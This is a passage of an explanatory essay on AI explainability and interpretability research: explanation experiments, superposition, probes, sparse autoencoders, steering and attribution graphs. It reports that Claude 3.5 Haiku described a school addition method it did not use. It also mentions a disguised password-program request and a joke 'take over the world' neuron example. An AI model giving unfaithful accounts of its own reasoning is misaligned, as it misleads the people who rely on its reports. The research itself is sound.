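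A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), warned lenders not to pick a reason from the agency's sample form unless it was the real reason. The agency has since withdrawn both circulars. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* dates the withdrawal to 12 May 2025, when the agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents under new leadership, and adds that the agency has dropped most of its enforcement actions. The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, on which the circulars were based. Lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons, and applicants can still sue, but the agency is now less likely to act against a lender that uses an unchecked explanation tool.

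### Do explanations improve decisions?

Article 13 is based on the assumption that people who can interpret a system's output will use it better. Researchers have tested this in several experiments, most of which showed little or no benefit.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted inputs, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's estimate. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its estimates were the same in every version.

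People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely and were worse at noticing large errors. For example, the model greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and participants who saw the weights corrected the estimate less than those who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the odd apartment. This is awkward for supporters of inherently interpretable models, because the explanation was completely faithful. But the participants were ordinary people recruited online and judging one apartment at a time. An auditor who studied the weights for an hour might well have noticed that bathrooms counted for too much.

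Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied post-hoc explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also from 2021. About 1,600 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They received advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, sometimes with an explanation such as highlighted words. People with advice did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not improve results beyond showing how confident the system was, but it made participants more likely to accept the system's advice, whether right or wrong.

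The most informative experiment on doctors is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a normal model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was at least 80. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

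| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations should have exposed the bias, since they highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis. Yet they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference too small to rule out chance. The study used written cases rather than real patients, and doctors with more time might look more closely. But the clinicians were trained to read X-rays, so lack of expertise is not an obvious explanation.

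Language models produce a more persuasive kind of explanation, in fluent prose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports a 2025 experiment with 308 people in which supporting details made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

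Wider research is consistent with these results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so some explanations could help even though the average effect was near zero.

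Explanations probably do help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route easy to check, people caught more of the system's mistakes. Highlighting a patch of lung doesn't make a diagnosis easier to check in this way, because the doctor still has to decide whether the patch shows pneumonia.

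The same reasoning explains why LIME worked with the wolves and huskies, where most of the students noticed the snow. The students were looking for a fault in the model, and it takes no expertise to see that snow is not part of a wolf, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Developers may therefore benefit from explanations that do little to help operators.

Changing how operators receive advice may help them more than explaining it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, although people liked the most effective designs least. Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias is weaker, since people can know about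 the bias and still rely on advice too much.

### Explanations and the right to contest

A refused applicant uses an explanation to find a factual mistake, an unlawful reason or a change she could make, whereas a loan officer uses it to try to predict defaults better than the model does. If the notice mentions a default that was really her brother's, she can point that out without knowing how the model works. None of the experiments above gave participants a decision to appeal against, so the poor results are not evidence against a right to reasons.

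The case for such a right rests mainly on legal argument. The Court of Justice reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian ministry's manual for businesses, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. In CK's dispute, for example, the information she received suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. This contradiction gave the Austrian court grounds to doubt the company's account.

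Most wrong explanations will not contradict the decision so openly, and an applicant who finds the stated reason plausible has no cause to appeal. Bansal's participants accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with an explanation, and applicants may accept wrong refusals in the same way. An applicant cannot check whether an explanation is faithful without access to the model, so her right depends on someone who has that access. In the EU, a regulator or court can inspect information that a company wants to keep secret. In the United States, the CFPB withdrew the circular in which it told lenders to check their explanation tools.

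## Can the concepts inside a trained network be identified?

A regulator who can inspect the inside of the bank's network may want to know which concepts it has learned, and whether one of them is race or a stand-in for race. Researchers use the term "feature" for a concept that a network represents internally. A feature that influences the output must be somewhere in the activations, but training does not label it.

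### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Some neurons conveniently represent one feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several apparently unrelated things. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has both kinds. Some of its neurons respond to curves, while the neuron mentioned earlier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made that neuron the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

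Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, are poor evidence of why a network made a decision. If a neuron in the bank's network responded both to recent defaults and to addresses in poor districts, the regulator could not tell from a high activation which of the two had counted against an applicant.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely corresponded to clean features, and investigated superposition, in which concepts overlap, as a possible reason. If concepts do overlap, each feature has a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

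Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to represent three features, and that their activations can be negative, as they can in many current models. The network can place the features 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)  
feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)  
feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If several features are present, their directions add up.

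| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is represented at full strength. When two appear together, they interfere and each is represented at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, about 3% of inputs contain at least one of them but only 0.03% contain two or more, so the network can represent a third feature with only occasional errors.

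Errors become stranger when more features share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five directions are 72 degrees apart and "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", then when those two are present, "apple" gets a reading of 0.62 although it is absent, while "dog" and "heart" get 0.19 each. Real networks have far more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the triangle, so a large network could store a great many features with little interference between any two.

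Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. If two neurons represent two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. The features do not interfere because their directions are perpendicular, and there are no more features than neurons. The distinction became important in 2026, when researchers began to dispute what the cat-and-car neuron showed.

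### Probes

If features are directions, the most direct way to find one is to start with examples. A regulator could take applicants who live in poor districts and applicants who do not, run them all through the bank's network and record the activations. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations h whether the concept is present:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

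Here w contains one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. The weights give a direction along which the two groups differ. If the probe also classifies new applicants correctly, the activations contain information about the district.

The network may still not use that information. Any network that receives addresses will probably have activations that reveal something about race, because address and race correlate, even if its later layers don't use those activations to infer race. A probe also finds only what someone has thought to look for. The regulator can test for poor districts because she already suspects that proxy, but she needs another method to find one she hasn't thought of.

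### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labelled examples. It is a second network, whose encoder turns the first network's activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec holds the direction of one feature, so the decoder describes the activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

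‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The triangle shows why the penalty matters. The activations (1, 0) equal feature 1 at strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so feature 1 at strength 2 plus the other two at strength 1 gives exactly the same activations. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the total strength is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so the penalty favours the first, simpler one. The penalty also biases the reported strengths downward. If λ is 0.2, the sum of the error and the penalty is lowest when the autoencoder reports feature 1 at 0.9 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Some later designs avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping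 a fixed number of the strongest features.

A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of features without names. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a small language model, arguing that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to an image model and reports finding curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and splitting some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

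### Steering as a test

A label describes when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects the output, researchers change its strength and watch what happens. This is steering:

h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α is the amount added. Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

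This is causal evidence, which neither a probe nor a label can provide. But a feature never reaches ten times its maximum in normal use, so the result does not show what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. For the bank, removing a feature would be more informative than amplifying it. The regulator could subtract the "poor district" direction from the model's activations for every applicant and count how many refusals became approvals.

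If features overlap, however, she would also disturb other concepts. Suppose only feature 2 of the triangle is present, and she removes the part of the activations along feature 1. The activations change from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the reading of feature 2 drops from 1 to 0.75. Some refusals might then change because she had weakened an unrelated concept, such as a recent default.

### The limits of sparse autoencoders

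Sparse autoencoders dominated the field for about two years, until their weaknesses became hard to ignore. The most basic weakness is that they reconstruct a network's activations incompletely. For *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An inspector who relies on the autoencoder's features is therefore studying a noticeably worse model, and the reconstruction may omit what she is looking for.

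The dictionary also depends on chance. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, but only about 30% of them were shared across runs. A regulator might find a "poor district" feature in one dictionary and nothing similar in the next, even though the bank's network had not changed. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

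Labels can mislead because they come from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God". Such a feature might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Using it to count references to God would then give the wrong number, even though its strongest examples all fitted the label.

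Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by giving image networks random weights. Other researchers later tested sparse autoencoders in much the same way and found that the usual summary scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the language model learned. One possible reason is that text already contains many overlapping patterns, which a network with random weights largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a score averaged over all of an autoencoder's features cannot show which ones do.

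The most damaging results for sparse autoencoders came from practical comparisons. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A classifier that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly less well than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

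Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets rather than a single task. They chose conditions in which a ready-made dictionary of concepts ought to help, such as very few labelled examples or many wrong labels. Classifiers built on autoencoder features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

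Both comparisons involved concepts that the researchers could name in advance and illustrate with examples. Probes work best on such concepts. The results provide little evidence about searching for unexpected concepts, the main reason to build a dictionary. A regulator could use an autoencoder to look for proxies she had not thought of, then train a probe to check each one.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

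Dictionaries of features are worth building only if the neurons themselves are unreadable. Cammarata challenged that assumption, and the supporting evidence he had helped to publish, in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called a working hypothesis.

His best example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he describes as a detector of pointed objects or, more exactly, V shapes. He had seen its images hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common. Two news reports support the V-shape description with details that "cats and cars" would not have predicted. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

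Other neurons do seem to combine different things, which Cammarata explains by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it extends from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary. Superposition predicts instead that a network will combine unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

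Some neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turned out to respond to a common pattern that researchers had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", but also to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

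The essay also describes an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had contained almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If lack of space caused superposition, the smallest versions should instead have had the most jumbled neurons. This is good evidence about one family of image models, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons counted as readable.

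Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the audit treats these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He advises treating these percentages as a rough guide, because they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

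### How much has changed since 2023?

Earlier results were much lower than 90%. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. But Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and counted whole neurons instead of poles. It also measured how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, not how many jobs the neuron has.

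A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, though a looser standard for what counts as one main meaning might explain part of it.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. A determined reader can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among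 other things, all made in Italy. The Italian origin could be the neuron's real meaning or a coincidence. To find out, researchers would have to try other Italian products and similar products from elsewhere. The V-shape explanation has passed a small test of this kind.

Nanda's objection about combinations of neurons would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The same problem arises in the triangle, where someone who gave both neurons sensible labels would still miss the three features, because each feature is a combination of activations. Ruling out harmful combinations requires tracing how neurons affect one another, for instance with attribution graphs, which map those effects for a single output.

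### The technical paper and other replies

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the promised technical paper that critics of the essay had asked to see. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. The results support the essay's general argument, but they don't confirm its figure of 90% because the essay was about a different model.

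They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations. This weakens the objection that Cammarata ignored weak activations. However, a model might still need them for behaviour that rarely appears in the test text, where losing it would barely change the average error.

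The researchers then traced what makes each neuron active and how later neurons use its output, and sorted these patterns into groups. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that occasionally does a different job involving tornadoes.

The strongest part of the paper tests whether descriptions make correct predictions, which is what the invented Italian neuron would need. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a separate model had to work from the description alone:

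- It could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since "Colorado" and "American states" would both pass if the random passages were about cookery.
- It estimated the neuron's activation for each token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put in these estimates where it would have been strongly active, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
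- It wrote passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% figure is the most informative of these results because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron, but it applies only to strong activations. It is also unclear how far the findings extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but regretted that nobody outside the large companies can tell whether the methods apply to models with secret architectures.

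Independent support came two weeks later from a research programme at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. An automatic description of when the neuron is active had not mentioned John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not settle whether each neuron has one meaning overall, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

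These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Between layers, a language model carries each token's vector along the residual stream, which neurons read from and add to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suspects that features overlap in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that overlap in both places would cause too much interference, and that saving space matters more in the stream. If she is right, an inspector could read neurons directly but would still need probes or dictionaries for the stream's vectors.

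Readable neurons are attractive for practical work because they require no second network and no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text to detect it. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. A regulator should therefore still begin with a probe if she suspects that the bank's network uses poor districts as a stand-in for race, and turn to the neurons if she has no specific suspicion.

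## Can the steps of a network's computation be traced?

Even with a reliable label for every neuron, a regulator would still need to know which parts of the bank's network affect which others to understand how it gets from an applicant's address to a refusal. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Researchers find circuits mainly by experiment, changing something inside the network and observing the effect on later parts.

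### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, calls the gold standard for finding out what causes an output. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, such as these:

- "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the next word should be "Mary")
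- "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" (the next word should be "John")

The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the Mary sentence, whose answer is "Mary", and store its activations.
2. Run it on the other sentence and record how strongly it prefers "John".
3. Run that other sentence again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same place in the network, and let the later layers compute as usual.
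4. Check whether the output has moved towards "Mary".

Suppose the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" is 3 in the stored run and −3 in the other, and that the patch raises −3 to 1. Then:

effect of the patch = (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.67

The single activation restored two thirds of the difference. Repeating the experiment for every part of the network shows where the decisive information is at each stage. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used experiments like this to identify a circuit for such sentences in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The person who receives the drink is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification. It became a standard example because researchers had previously found most of their circuits in image models.

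A regulator could patch the bank's network in the same way, using two applicants who differ only in their address, one approved and one refused. If copying one activation from the approved applicant's run into the other's changes the refusal to an approval, that activation carries information about the address, and the network uses that information in its decision. A probe could show only that the activation carries the information, not whether the network uses it.

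A patch with no effect is harder to interpret. If two parts of the network do the same job, replacing either one may change nothing because the other still does it. The choice of inputs also limits what the experiment can find. In both sentences above, the next word should be a name, so patching between them cannot locate the parts that recognise this. Testing every part, let alone every combination, is slow. Attribution patching is faster but somewhat less precise, using gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

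### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Patching locates information but does not identify the concepts involved. In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method that attempts to do both. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a single prompt and the next token.

The first step is to train a replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention but uses features instead of neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the neurons' computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small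 commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The replacement is far from exact. On test prompts that excluded the easiest ones, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original neurons only half the time. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add error terms, the differences between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's, and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The replacement then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but the error terms have no known meaning and nothing in the graph accounts for them.

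With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8, and a "capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6. Neither is enough alone, but their total of 1.4 activates the "Austin" feature.

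Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning program removes the features and connections that influence the output least. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. People then label the features and group those that play a similar role. For example, in a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". The model only had to produce the organisation's initials, so the researchers treated all three as one. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every case.

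The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by steering groups of features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out by first identifying the state.

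The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other connected Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

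For the most convincing test, the researchers first ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap would not have produced California's capital.

In experiments that test a graph, Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the technique does not determine in advance.

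### 36 + 59

Haiku also correctly adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two main routes operating at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. A pupil would instead add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

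Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the size estimate mostly intact but changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. This fits the proposed method. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2. The graph correctly separates the last digit from the size, but it does not fully predict the effect of suppressing features.

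When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They also traced how it produced the answer in that conversation, and found the same features as when it was given only the sum. Haiku's explanation was plausible but not faithful to its computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A loan officer who asked a language model why it had rejected an applicant might likewise get a textbook account of credit assessment instead of an account of how the model reached its decision.

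The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model could predict the citation's year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result is stronger evidence for the feature's label than the original sum, because nobody wrote the citation to test arithmetic.

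Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled such features. Based on examples of text, they thought the feature for 6 plus 9 meant that the answer ends in 5. They discovered the mistake when they plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which showed that it does not activate for 7 plus 8, even though that sum also ends in 5. A concept such as creditworthiness has no equivalent set of examples, so errors in its label would be harder to notice.

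### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected the two cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One major gap is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the text after option B, but did not show the important step, how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They found the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the computation depends mainly on attention.

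The error terms can also hide the whole explanation. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but they could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was error. The transcoder probably works worst on text unlike its training data, which is a serious weakness for an inspector looking for dangerous behaviour on unusual inputs.

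A graph normally shows only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has features that make it say it cannot answer. These are active by default, but features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher may need to learn why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Millions of other features are inactive too, so she has to know roughly what she is looking for.

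Error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's, but they don't ensure that the two models work the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Researchers could avoid this problem by drawing the graphs with neurons if neurons are as readable as Cammarata claims, but in 2025 neurons did much worse than transcoder features on the team's measures of interpretability and completeness.

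The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 credit decisions would take one expert about a year and a half, and real credit applications would usually be longer than those prompts.

Each graph also explains only one output on one prompt. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so even this simple behaviour involved different features in different contexts. Connections that hold across prompts are harder to interpret, partly because two features can have a strong connection but never be active together. A regulator who traced one refusal to an old address would have good reason to examine other refusals, but could not assume that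 the network had reached them in the same way.

### When several explanations fit

A more basic problem is that several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under their assumptions, only one value is consistent with the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of possible explanations.

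One network had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute it, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If A and B are both true, the step "A or B" in the first formula is true, while both bracketed steps in the second are false.

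Méloux and colleagues studied a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons. They removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still performed the task perfectly. When they looked for logical operations that matched the neurons' activations, they found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for groups of neurons that, when altered, behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one.

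As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Looking for the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for language models, which learn far more tasks and work differently. Also, a circuit that can perform a task once the rest of the network is removed may not be the one the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

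How much this matters depends on the purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict a network's output may be content with either of two circuits. It matters more to the bank's developer, because if two explanations place the use of addresses in different groups of neurons, she doesn't know which group to change.

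### Judging explanations by their predictions

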